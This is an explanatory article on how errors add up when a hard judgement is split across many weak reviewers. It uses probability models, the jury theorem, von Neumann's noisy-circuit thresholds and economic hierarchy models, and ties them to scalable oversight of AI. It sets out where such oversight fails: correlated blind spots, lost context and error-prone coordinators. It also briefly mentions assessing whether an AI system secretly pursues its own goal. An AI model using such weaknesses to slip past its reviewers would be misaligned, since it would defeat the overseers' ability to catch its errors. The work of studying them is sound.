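# How errors compound when hard questions are split across many weak reviewers

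## What it means to split a question among reviewers

Some questions are too long or too technical for any one available person to judge. People often split such a question into parts, give the parts to different reviewers, and combine their answers into a verdict on the whole. Banks, hospitals and software firms do versions of this, and since about 2018 artificial intelligence researchers have studied it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work has become too difficult for their supervisors to judge unaided. The reviewers, who may be people or AI models, are called weak because each lacks the time, skill or access to judge the whole question reliably. Whether their combined verdict is as accurate as their separate answers depends a good deal on how the question was split.

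A hundred-page technical report on a new chemical plant might make 100 claims, one per page, about steel, valves, pumps and staffing, and conclude that the plant is safe to open. No available reviewer can understand the whole report, and each has time for only a page or two. Together, the reviewers may accept the report when its conclusion is false (a false acceptance) or reject it when its conclusion is true (a false rejection). A false acceptance opens an unsafe plant, while a false rejection keeps a safe one idle, so the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful.

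### Chains, panels and trees

Decomposition gives reviewers different parts of the report, so one person checks the claim about the valves and another checks the claim about the steel. This helps when a report is too long for one reader, but information then has to pass between people. Redundancy gives several reviewers the same part and combines their verdicts, usually by a vote, to reduce the effect of individual slips. It does not correct a slip that all of them make.

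Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, build a model of AI systems around this distinction. In their account, an AI model becomes less reliable as it has more material to read. A fresh copy starts without that material, but some information is lost in the handoff. Repeated answers help only to the extent that they fail in different ways. They argue that much of the current disagreement over whether several AI agents outperform one comes from varying one of these quantities while holding the others fixed.

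Three simple arrangements cover most of what follows:

```
Chain:  pages 1-2 -> reviewer 1 -> note -> reviewer 2 (pages 3-4)
        -> note -> ... -> reviewer 50 -> verdict
Panel:  page 40 -> reviewers 1, 2 and 3, working apart -> vote
Tree:   100 pages -> 100 reviewers -> 10 coordinators
        -> 1 chief reviewer -> verdict
```

The last reviewer in the chain knows only as much about page 1 as 49 successive notes have preserved. The panel provides only redundancy. In the tree, nobody reads more than about a page, since each coordinator sees ten short verdicts and the chief reviewer sees ten short summaries. Assigning a panel of three to every page of the tree combines both methods, but requires 311 people instead of 111. Chains can include panels too. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that split a puzzle into a million single moves, had copies of a model vote on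 each move, and finished without an error.

Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate thinking, gives a small example of the tree in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person who must multiply 351 by 5,019 asks one helper for 300 times 5,019, another for 50 times 5,019, and a third to add those two results and one more 5,019. No helper needs to know what the calculation is for. The person at the top carries more of the risk than any helper, because if she divides the work badly or misreads the results, the answer is wrong however good the helpers were.

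### How a split review goes wrong

The simplest failure is a component error, a wrong answer to one of the parts. For example, a reviewer might not notice that the text on a page gives the steel's temperature limit as 400 degrees while the table beneath it gives 300.

In a composition error, the overall answer is wrong even though the reviewers answered every part correctly. Suppose page 20 of a safety report claims that the vent pipe can carry everything valve A releases, and page 70 makes the same claim for valve B. Both claims are true, but each valve can fill 60 per cent of the pipe, and in a fire both open at once. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. To add 1160 and 2245, split each number into its first two and last two digits, then add the matching parts, which gives 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both sums are right,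 but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the 1 in 105 should have been carried into the 33. When the researchers trained a small AI model on its own answers, joined in this way, it improved for a while and then got worse. Removing every sum with a carry across the split restored the improvement. They could do this because the sums that splitting will spoil can be identified exactly, but a safety report comes with no list of such cases.

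Contributors also have trouble noticing composition errors. Ought worried that the overall work could go wrong without any contributor making what looks like a mistake locally, because nobody sees all of it. One of its suggestions was to let a contributor inspect the entire tree of questions and answers, but it conceded that inspecting a very large tree in many small pieces may be as hard as the original problem.

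Lost context is information that a reviewer needs to judge a part but never receives. Page 31 of the plant report contains the claim that the seals last ten years at operating temperature. The operating temperature is on page 4, which went to someone else, so the reviewer assumes an ordinary figure and approves the claim. She reasons well from what she has, and more care would not help.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 records of AI agents working in teams that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses what the sender wanted. The estimate rests mainly on two of the five systems sampled, and the paper treats the resulting loss as an upper bound. Material is also lost on the way back up. In a separate set of records, when a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned it only 57 per cent of the time. Some of the unmentioned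 results presumably deserved to be dropped, so less than 43 per cent were wrongly lost, but whatever loss there is occurs at every level of a tree.

Textbook accounts of decomposition tend to assume that lost context and composition errors won't occur. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a chapter from a French AI safety centre, says that a good split lets reviewers do the parts independently and lets someone then combine the results. Context is lost when the parts are less independent than they looked, and composition errors appear when the results don't combine in the obvious way. The chapter gives the example of summarising a book, where each summariser handles a paragraph without needing to understand the book. *AGISF Week 4*, a 2023 summary of a course on AI safety, describes a real AI system of this kind and notes that its summaries are mostly good but may miss the high-level plot.

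Redundancy can fail when errors are correlated, meaning that reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same items. If three engineers check the corrosion claim on page 40 and all three learned the same outdated formula, they can vote unanimously for a false claim. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far errors overlap on a large set of safety-related questions. On their scale, 0 means that one reviewer's mistakes are statistically unrelated to another's, and 1 means that the two err on exactly the same questions. Two leading AI models scored 0.60 with each other. Committees of three people scored 0.41 with a model, so they gave a better second opinion than another model did, though still far from an independent one.

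Escalation guards against several of these failures. The reviewer of page 62 finds a metal-fatigue calculation she cannot follow and passes it to a metallurgist, who is too busy to read the other 99 pages. This uses expert time where it is most useful, but only if the weak reviewer knows she needs help. Escalation would not have helped the engineers with the outdated formula, because they had no reason to pass anything on.

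### How the whole depends on its parts

How much harm one wrong answer does depends on how the conclusion relies on the claims. In the strictest case, the plant is safe only if all 100 claims are true. Accepting a single false claim is then enough for a false acceptance, and the chance of at least one such error grows with the number of claims. Anchan and Sen's basic model likewise assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does.

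An experiment by Shin and colleagues has the same structure. An AI model had to find a route through a row of rooms, and a wrong turn in one room could ruin the whole route. The researchers trained models of differing skill over repeated rounds, each on its own single-room routes joined end to end. A model that began with 99.4 per cent accuracy on single rooms ended with 80.9 per cent on rows of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began with 79.9 per cent ended with 19.4 per cent. Part of that gap built up during training because the weaker model was learning from its own mistakes, so the figures do not cleanly measure how errors multiply in a one-off review.

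At the other extreme, one good part is enough. If the report offers several separate demonstrations that the main tank cannot burst, only one of them has to be sound. Fault-finding works the same way. When every claim must hold, a single reviewer can refute the report by correctly identifying one false claim. The same report can therefore be easier to refute than to accept. But somebody has to recognise the good part. In a model by Tang and colleagues that Anchan and Sen discuss, the system picks the right answer only with some fixed probability, even when one of its agents has already found it.

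Often the parts are averaged, or at least weighed together. If the report estimates the plant's yearly accident costs from 100 small estimates, a reviewer who lets through one figure that is too high shifts the total a little, and a colleague who lets through one that is too low shifts it back. Errors in the same direction don't cancel. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research papers, each of which gives some evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten independent pieces of evidence would be reassuring, but if all ten papers rest on the same unproven theory of how such systems behave, they may all fail together, so they are much less reassuring. This is a statistical kind of composition error, in which each paper can be correct within its stated uncertainty while the combined judgement is badly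 overconfident.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that the difficulty shrinks when fewer pieces of evidence have to be combined, and vanishes if one experiment is decisive. But the conclusion then depends heavily on whoever chose which evidence to examine. Most real reports mix the types. A conclusion may weigh ten considerations, each of which depends on a string of claims that all have to be true.

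### Why AI researchers took up the idea

Developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people whether the output is good. As the output gets longer and more complicated, Shi and colleagues write, the human at the end of the process is "fast becoming the weak link". Scalable oversight refers to methods that would let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Several of these methods, including debate between AI systems, rely on breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider how this could help assess AI safety. AI agents may soon do much of the research into whether the next AI system is safe, and somebody will have to combine their many findings into a single assessment. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting up the assessment is useful as long as people can judge each part more reliably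 than the whole, and they regard how far that holds as an open question.

The idea has two closely related origins. One is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or grade. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give that combined answer in one step. Each improved model supplies the copies for the next round, so the team can take on slightly harder questions each time. One of the paper's examples is finding the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, where the person would look at small pieces as needed and never at the whole. In the experiments, the method learned to solve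 five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as fast as ordinary training with the correct answers supplied. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether people can split up realistic problems.

The other origin is a thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You will probably fail. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to assistants who are exactly as able and motivated as you, and who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive instantly. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, which makes 10,000 at the second level, and so on. Factored cognition is the research programme that studies what people could and could not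 do by splitting difficult thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks.

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* assumes, for simplicity, that all reviewers are well motivated, have the same background knowledge, and work only for a short time. A typical task is to look at the first step of a plan and suggest one way it could go wrong. In a talk, Ought (2018) said that an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook looked especially hard to handle this way. Someone who has worked through the earlier chapters has developed habits and concepts that a reviewer doesn't have time to form in 15 minutes.

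Christiano and colleagues describe the optimistic expectation that a person coordinating several copies of an AI model can get better answers than one copy gives alone, much as organisations often outperform individuals. The sceptical view, which Ought itself called reasonable, is that some problems cannot be solved through any number of short tasks done without context. Otherwise, a group could do work that now takes years of learning even if none of its members had learned it.

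## Probability models of how errors add up or cancel

Suppose that the 100 claims in the chemical plant report, if all true, establish that the plant is safe, and that each reviewer has everything she needs to judge her page. The only remaining problem is that reviewers make mistakes. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance is still only 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of 100 correct verdicts, each reviewer would have to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time. If a single objection is enough to reject the report, most of these mistakes keep safe plants closed, a problem that economists have studied in chains of approval.

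Redundancy prevents many of these errors. If three independent reviewers judge each claim by majority vote, the verdict is wrong only when at least two of them err. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about once in 138 claims, and the chance that all 100 verdicts are correct rises to 48 per cent.

Now suppose that one claim in 100, on average, is a blind spot that every reviewer gets wrong, like the corrosion claim that three engineers checked with the same outdated formula. To keep the comparison fair, the reviewers do slightly better on the other claims, so that each is still right 95 per cent of the time overall.

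| Reviewers per claim | All 100 verdicts right, independent errors | All 100 verdicts right, 1% shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 48% | 23% |
| 5 | 89% | 34% |
| 7 | 98% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 37% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the success rate above 37 per cent, because that is the chance that a report contains no blind spot. The first row is the same in both columns, so someone who tested the reviewers one at a time would find them right 95 per cent of the time in either case. They could not tell from this whether panels of seven would succeed 98 per cent of the time or 36 per cent.

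### What holds without independence

When a whole is right only if every part is right, two limits hold however the parts' errors are related. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that the whole cannot be more reliable than its least reliable part, and that its error rate cannot exceed the sum of the parts' error rates. These limits can be far apart. Shin and colleagues give the example of ten parts, each reviewed with 90 per cent accuracy. If all ten reviewers err on the same tenth of reports, perhaps because those reports are badly written, the whole is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors all fall on different reports, every report has exactly one wrong part and the whole is never right. If their errors are independent, the whole is right 35 per cent of the time.

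Overlap between errors therefore helps when the errors fall in different parts of the same report, since a report with three wrong parts is no more spoiled than a report with one. But it hurts when reviewers of the same part err together, because the vote then fails to correct their errors.

Shin and colleagues also derive a bound that includes composition errors. Let c be the chance that at least one part is wrong, and let d be the chance that the overall answer would be wrong even if every part were right. Next to the real review, imagine a second review of the same report in which nobody makes a mistake on any part and the same rule combines the answers. Whenever the real reviewers make no mistakes, the two reviews are identical, so the real one fails only if the imaginary one does. In the remaining cases, which have probability c, assume the worst. It follows that

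```
total error ≤ c + d
```

and c is at most the sum of the error rates on the separate parts. Nothing in the argument requires independence between parts.

With one reviewer per claim, the 100 error rates of 5 per cent add up to 500 per cent, so the bound is useless. With panels of seven, each claim has an error rate of about 0.019 per cent, and the sum is 1.9 per cent. This is close to the exact error rate behind the 98 per cent in the table, so dropping the assumption that errors on different claims are independent barely changes the result. If 3 per cent of reports also contain a trap like the two valves that share a vent pipe, the total error is at most 4.9 per cent.

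Total error is also at least d − c, so once the reviewers are very good, it is close to d and improving them further hardly helps. The bound subtracts c because a component error can occasionally cancel a composition error, as when an engineer wrongly rejects the claim about valve A and so stops an unsafe plant from opening.

The bound also implies that splitting beats judging the whole directly if c + d is smaller than the error rate of direct judgement on the same problems. People can estimate c by checking reviewers on small questions with known answers, but d is harder to estimate because it requires whole problems with known answers, which are scarce for the hardest questions.

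### Majority votes and the jury theorem

The benefit of voting has been known since 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies to a yes-or-no question with a correct answer when each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more reliable as an odd-sized group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. This happens because, with enough votes, the share that are correct settles near each voter's probability of being right, which is above one half.

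The number of voters needed for a reliable majority depends heavily on how accurate each voter is. Aksu states a standard bound, under which a majority of n voters with accuracy p errs with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). This guarantees 99 per cent accuracy with 231 voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, but with voters who are right 55 per cent of the time, it takes 923. Halving the margin above 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number of voters needed. If voters are right less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to err as the panel grows.

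Adding less able reviewers and taking a majority vote can also reduce accuracy, even when all the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose a reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time is joined by two who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right only 82 per cent of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the stronger one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent merely because the voters do not influence each other. A secret ballot prevents influence, but the voters may still have read the same misleading evidence, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room, and any of these common causes makes them more likely to err together.

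The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's independence and competence conditions, because holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible. Among claims with the same evidence and the same background training, reviewers' remaining errors may well be independent. But some sets of common causes are misleading, so the typical reviewer is wrong more often than right on those claims and the competence condition fails.

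A later version of the theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for misleading cases. It requires only that voters' competence be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a limit, which is the share of cases where voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share where they are equally likely to be either. The blind-spot example does not meet this requirement, because reviewers are certain to err on 1 per cent of claims and are not certain to be right on any, but the same formula gives its limit. Reviewers are more likely to be right than wrong on the other 99 per cent of claims, so accuracy per claim approaches 99 per cent and the chance of 100 correct verdicts approaches 37 per cent.

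### The effective number of reviewers

Three reviewers who always err together are worth one. To put a number on less extreme cases, take the share of a panel's votes that are right, and ask how much it varies. For n reviewers of accuracy p whose errors have average correlation r, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as

```
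p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

If errors are independent, r is 0 and the second factor disappears. A correlated panel therefore varies as much as an independent panel of this size:

```
effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, ten reviewers count as 5.3 and a hundred as 9.2. At 0.6, close to the overlap that Shi and colleagues found between two leading AI models, three reviewers count as 1.4 and a thousand as less than 1.7. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), this ceiling applies to panels of interchangeable members, not to every pattern of correlation.

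Even weak correlation does a lot of damage when every claim must be right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from AI models, derives the accuracy of a majority of three when claims vary smoothly in difficulty and the voters are otherwise independent:

```
p × (p + r(1 − p)) × (3 − 2p + r(2p − 1)) / (1 + r)
```

When r = 0, this reduces to the ordinary majority formula, and when r = 1, it reduces to p, the accuracy of one voter. In the plant report example, each claim has three reviewers who are each right 95 per cent of the time. The chance of 100 correct verdicts is 48 per cent with no correlation and 15 per cent with a correlation of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.6, it is below 1 per cent, hardly better than with one reviewer per claim.

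The effective number can also mislead, because it measures how much the votes vary, not how often the majority is wrong. If half the claims are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer gets 99 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones right, the correlation is 0.16, which caps the effective number at about six. Yet a large enough panel will get practically every claim right, because each reviewer is right more than half the time even on the hard claims. The blind-spot example has a similar correlation of 0.19 and a cap of about five, but there no panel's accuracy per claim exceeds 99 per cent.

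*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a majority's accuracy by feeding the effective number into a bell curve. In the blind-spot example, that approximation would put a very large panel's error at about one claim in a million, but the true figure is one in 100. Aksu proves that shared causes keep the error rate above a fixed minimum, however many reviewers are added, if and only if those causes can push reviewers' accuracy below one half.

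Another common model always has such a floor. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each reviewer's judgement depends on shared luck and private luck, both following a bell curve. A huge panel averages out the private luck, but the shared luck is sometimes bad enough to mislead almost everyone. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies the same kind of model to reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time, using the range of correlations it measured between AI models of different families. A majority vote of infinitely many such reviewers would still make between 21 and 90 per cent as many mistakes as one reviewer.

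### Voting until one answer is ahead by k

Panels of fixed size waste votes, because most claims need few and a handful need many. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use a rule that adds votes where reviewers disagree. Copies of an AI model answer the same small question until one answer has k more votes than any other. The paper analyzes the worst case, in which each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same answer.

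They get the chance that the right answer wins from the gambler's ruin problem, an old puzzle about two players who bet until one of them is broke. A shorter argument leads to the same result. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second has k more wrong than right, so the first is more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, however long the sequence is. Every winning sequence pairs with a losing one in this way. The same factor therefore gives the overall odds, and

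```
chance that the right answer wins = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)
```

If each vote is 95 per cent accurate, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading verdict is right by 19. The odds are 19 to 1 with a lead of one, 361 to 1 with a lead of two, and 6,859 to 1 with a lead of three. If each of the plant report's 100 claims needs a lead of three, all the verdicts are right 98.6 per cent of the time. This is slightly more accurate than using panels of seven and takes an average of 3.3 votes per claim, fewer than half as many.

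This is also why the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. To keep the overall chance of success constant, a task with 19 times as many steps needs an error rate per step about 19 times smaller, which one extra vote of lead provides. For a 95 per cent chance of overall success, 100 steps need a lead of three and a million steps need a lead of six. The total number of votes grows a little faster than the number of steps. In their own run of more than a million steps, Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because their model erred far less often than once in 20.

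Voting also costs more when each vote covers more steps. Two voters agree on a sequence of m steps only when their whole sequences match, and long sequences are rarely entirely correct. In the model, the cost per step rises in proportion to 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy on a single step. At 95 per cent accuracy, voting on blocks of 100 steps would cost about 160 times as much per step as voting on single steps.

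A similar multiplication applies to checkers who pass or fail a claim. Aksu shows that a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the checker's pass rate on true claims divided by their pass rate on false ones. A checker who passes 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones multiplies the odds by 19. A lenient checker who passes 95 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones multiplies them by only 1.06. It would take passes from about 54 independent lenient checkers to match one pass from the first checker, and all 54 would pass a true claim only about 6 per cent of the time.

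The logarithm holds only if voters usually get each step right. If voters have a 40 per cent success rate on a single step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23 per cent, and requiring a lead of six reduces it to 8 per cent. If that step fails, the whole task fails. Shared blind spots are worse still, because every voter gives the same wrong answer and voting stops at the earliest possible point on the claims where further review would be most valuable.

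### When the combining step also errs

A program can count votes without error, but a coordinator who reads three written reviews and forms her own view is another weak reviewer. She may get the claim wrong even when two of the three reviews are right. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), based on lectures from 1952, analyses this problem for machines made of unreliable components.

Errors gradually erase a message if nothing corrects them. If each person in a chain passes on a yes-or-no fact and reverses it with probability e, the message's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e at every step. In the chain of 50 reviewers, a fact from page 1 passes through 49 notes. If each note has a 5 per cent chance of reversing it, the last reviewer's version is right 50.3 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance, it is right 69 per cent of the time. Von Neumann stressed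 that irrelevant output, which no longer depends on the input, is a greater danger than incorrect output.

His remedy is a component that takes three copies of a signal and outputs the majority, but outputs the opposite with probability e. If each copy is independently wrong with probability x, at least two are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the component works, or if the majority is right and the component fails:

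```
new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)
```

Another layer of voting helps only if the new error is smaller than x. The boundary cases are those where the two are equal. One of them is always x = ½, since coin tosses go in and coin tosses come out. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation:

```
(1 − 2e)x² − (1 − 2e)x + e = 0
```

It has two different real solutions only if its discriminant, (1 − 2e)² − 4e(1 − 2e), is positive. This factors into (1 − 2e)(1 − 6e), so if a component works more often than not, e must be below 1/6. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) uses the discriminant where von Neumann calculated the solutions explicitly.

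Below the threshold, repeated layers move the error towards the smaller solution, which is roughly e + 3e². With coordinators who fail 5 per cent of the time, an initial error of 20 per cent falls to 14, then 10, then 7.5, and settles at 5.9. At or above one in six, layers only increase the error. With coordinators who fail 20 per cent of the time, an initial error of 5 per cent rises to 20, then 26, then 30, and approaches 50.

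A coordinator who clears the threshold can still raise the error rate. Reviewers who err 5 per cent of the time are already below the 5.9 per cent at which the error rate settles across layers, so adding a coordinator with the same error rate raises the error on each claim to 5.7 per cent. In the plant review, three reviewers and one such coordinator per claim would get all 100 verdicts right 0.3 per cent of the time, about half as often as one reviewer per claim with no coordinator.

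The figure of one in six applies to majorities of three. Sun extends the calculation to larger majorities, and the thresholds come to about 23 per cent for five inputs and 27 per cent for seven. Sun also describes a result by Evans and Schulman that no circuit whose components have at most three inputs can compute reliably if their error rate is above about 21 per cent.

A tree of reviewers faces a stricter requirement, because its coordinators combine different answers as well as repeated ones. A component that merges three different signals may go wrong if any of them is wrong, so their errors add up, whereas a vote would suppress them. Von Neumann's full construction alternates merging with voting, and it needs components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) calls these two limits the denoising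 threshold and the computation threshold. Von Neumann noted that extra rounds of voting would raise the 0.73 per cent limit, though never above one in six. He also called the construction impractical, because each additional layer roughly triples the number of components.

No arrangement that ends in a single component can be more reliable than that component. If the chief reviewer is wrong 5 per cent of the time whatever the coordinators tell her, the final verdict is wrong at least 5 per cent of the time. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and reading the answer from the state of most of them. The equivalent in a review would be a panel at the top whose votes are counted mechanically.

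### Averages

Adding claims to a chain makes it less likely that all of them are true, but adding estimates to a sum or average can make the result more accurate in percentage terms. Suppose the plant's yearly accident costs are the sum of 100 estimates of $10,000, each typically off by $2,000, or 20 per cent. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, many of them cancel, and the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of estimates. The total of $1 million is then typically off by $20,000, or 2 per cent.

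Correlation limits the benefit here too, by the same variance formula. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the total is typically off by $66,000, and more estimates of the same quality could never bring the typical error below 6.3 per cent.

The two patterns can also interact. Suppose the majority of nine independent lines of argument decides a conclusion. Each line rests on ten claims and points the wrong way if its reviewers misjudge any of them. At 95 per cent accuracy per claim, each line is right 60 per cent of the time and the majority is right 73 per cent of the time. With 20 claims per line, these figures fall to 36 and 19 per cent. At this accuracy, a line with 14 or more claims is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding more lines of that length makes the conclusion less reliable.

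## Economic models of who must approve

A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time might err mostly by approving unsafe plants or mostly by rejecting safe ones. Her accuracy figure doesn't show which, and the difference matters because a rule for combining verdicts usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Economists began studying this tradeoff in the 1980s, using models of firms that must choose among investment projects.

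*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) sets out the simplest model. A fraction α of projects are good and gain x₁, while the rest are bad and lose x₂. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Reviewers have some skill, so p₁ is larger than p₂, and they make their mistakes independently. Because they cannot share everything they know, the model lets them tell each other only yes or no. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

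Suppose for now that every reviewer of the plant report can judge all of it, and that each approves 80 per cent of safe plants and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. If p is the probability that one reviewer approves a plant, a hierarchy of two approves it with probability p², because both must say yes. A polyarchy of two approves it if the first reviewer says yes, or if the first says no and the second says yes, so the probability is p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

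| Arrangement | Safe plants accepted | Unsafe plants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |

### Split decisions

When the two reviewers agree, it makes no difference which rule they work under. The rules differ only on split decisions, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. Two reviewers split on a project with probability 2p(1 − p), so the polyarchy does better if the good projects among the splits are worth more than the bad ones cost:

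```
α x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂)
```

In the example, reviewers split on 32 per cent of safe plants and 42 per cent of unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe plants are equally common and the two mistakes are equally harmful, a split is a mild sign of danger, so the hierarchy is better.

Which structure does better depends on the mix of plants. If nine plants in ten are safe, then out of 100 reports the hierarchy wrongly rejects 32.4 and wrongly accepts 0.9, while the polyarchy wrongly rejects 3.6 and wrongly accepts 5.1. The polyarchy is far better if both mistakes are equally harmful. If a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the hierarchy causes 41.4 units of harm and the polyarchy 54.6. A single reviewer would cause 48, halfway between the two, because p² and p(2 − p) always average to p. Ignoring the cost of the second review, one of the two pairs is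 therefore always at least as good as a single reviewer, and the other is no better.

When αx₁ equals (1 − α)x₂, so that accepting everything would break even, the condition for preferring a polyarchy reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1. Strict reviewers, who reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones, therefore do better when rejected projects get a second review, while lenient reviewers do better when accepted projects must pass a second review.

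Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suspects that reviewers are especially likely to reject unfamiliar ideas, however good. One of his examples is Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which became a landmark in economics. Two journals rejected it, though one of them later accepted it. Sah argues that innovation would have suffered if there had been only one economics journal.

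### How to reduce both mistakes at once

Combining the two structures can reduce both false acceptances and false rejections. In one such arrangement, two separate pairs of reviewers read the plant report. A pair approves only if both members do, and the report passes if either pair approves. The probability of passing is 1 − (1 − p²)², which is 87 per cent for safe plants and 17 per cent for unsafe ones, better than one reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz loosely compare this arrangement to a market economy, where a project needs approval at every level of a firm, but any firm can approve it.

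This group of four now behaves like one better reviewer, so four such groups can be arranged in the same way, and so on:

| Reviewers | Safe plants accepted | Unsafe plants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 87% | 17% |
| 16 | 94% | 6% |
| 64 | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

Sah and Stiglitz state that repeating the construction approaches perfect screening for any reviewers with p₁ above p₂, provided the number of levels and groups suits them. With two pairs, an approval probability above 0.618 rises and one below it falls. Two pairs are therefore a poor choice if reviewers approve 50 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones, because the rate for good projects would fall to 44 per cent. With three pairs, these reviewers accept 58 per cent of good projects and 25 per cent of bad ones, so they do better on both than a single reviewer. The requirement is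 weaker than the jury theorem's, because reviewers need not be right more than half the time on each kind of project.

Cost prevents perfect screening in this model. Each round of the construction multiplies the staff by four, and the later rounds have fewer mistakes left to remove. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds that the elaborate structure isn't essential. It discusses Moore and Shannon's theorem about building reliable circuits from unreliable relays, and argues that the theorem gives perfect results because the number of components is unlimited. With unlimited reviewers, a plain vote also gives perfect results if the required share of approvals lies between p₂ and p₁. With 16 reviewers, a vote that requires nine approvals accepts 99.3 per cent of safe plants and 2.6 per cent of unsafe ones, which beats the nested arrangement of 16 on both counts.

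The nested arrangement needs fewer reviews, though, because a reviewer reads the report only if the earlier verdicts have left the outcome open. The nested group of 16 averages about 5.7 reviews per report, while the vote always takes 16. A committee of six that requires four approvals uses slightly more reviews than the nested group and does slightly worse, approving 90 per cent of good reports and 7 per cent of bad ones.

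### How many votes a committee should require

In the 1988 paper, a committee is a group of n reviewers who all judge every project, and a project passes if at least k of them approve. A committee makes the same decisions as a hierarchy when k = n and as a polyarchy when k = 1.

Sah explains the best choice of k as the smallest number of approvals at which accepting the project has a positive expected value. In the plant example, each approval multiplies the odds of safety by 80/30, or 2.67, and each refusal divides them by 70/20, or 3.5. If nine plants in ten are safe, a committee of seven should choose as follows:

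| Approvals required | Safe plants accepted | Unsafe plants accepted | Best if a false acceptance is this many times as harmful as a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 35% | 0.1 to 1.1 |
| 4 | 97% | 13% | 1.1 to 11 |
| 5 | 85% | 3% | 11 to 99 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.4% | 99 to 925 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.02% | 925 to 8,600 |

Beyond the last row, even seven approvals are too little evidence to open a plant. Unanimity is best only when a false acceptance is extremely harmful. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* similarly concludes that organisations that use pure hierarchies or polyarchies could usually choose a better rule.

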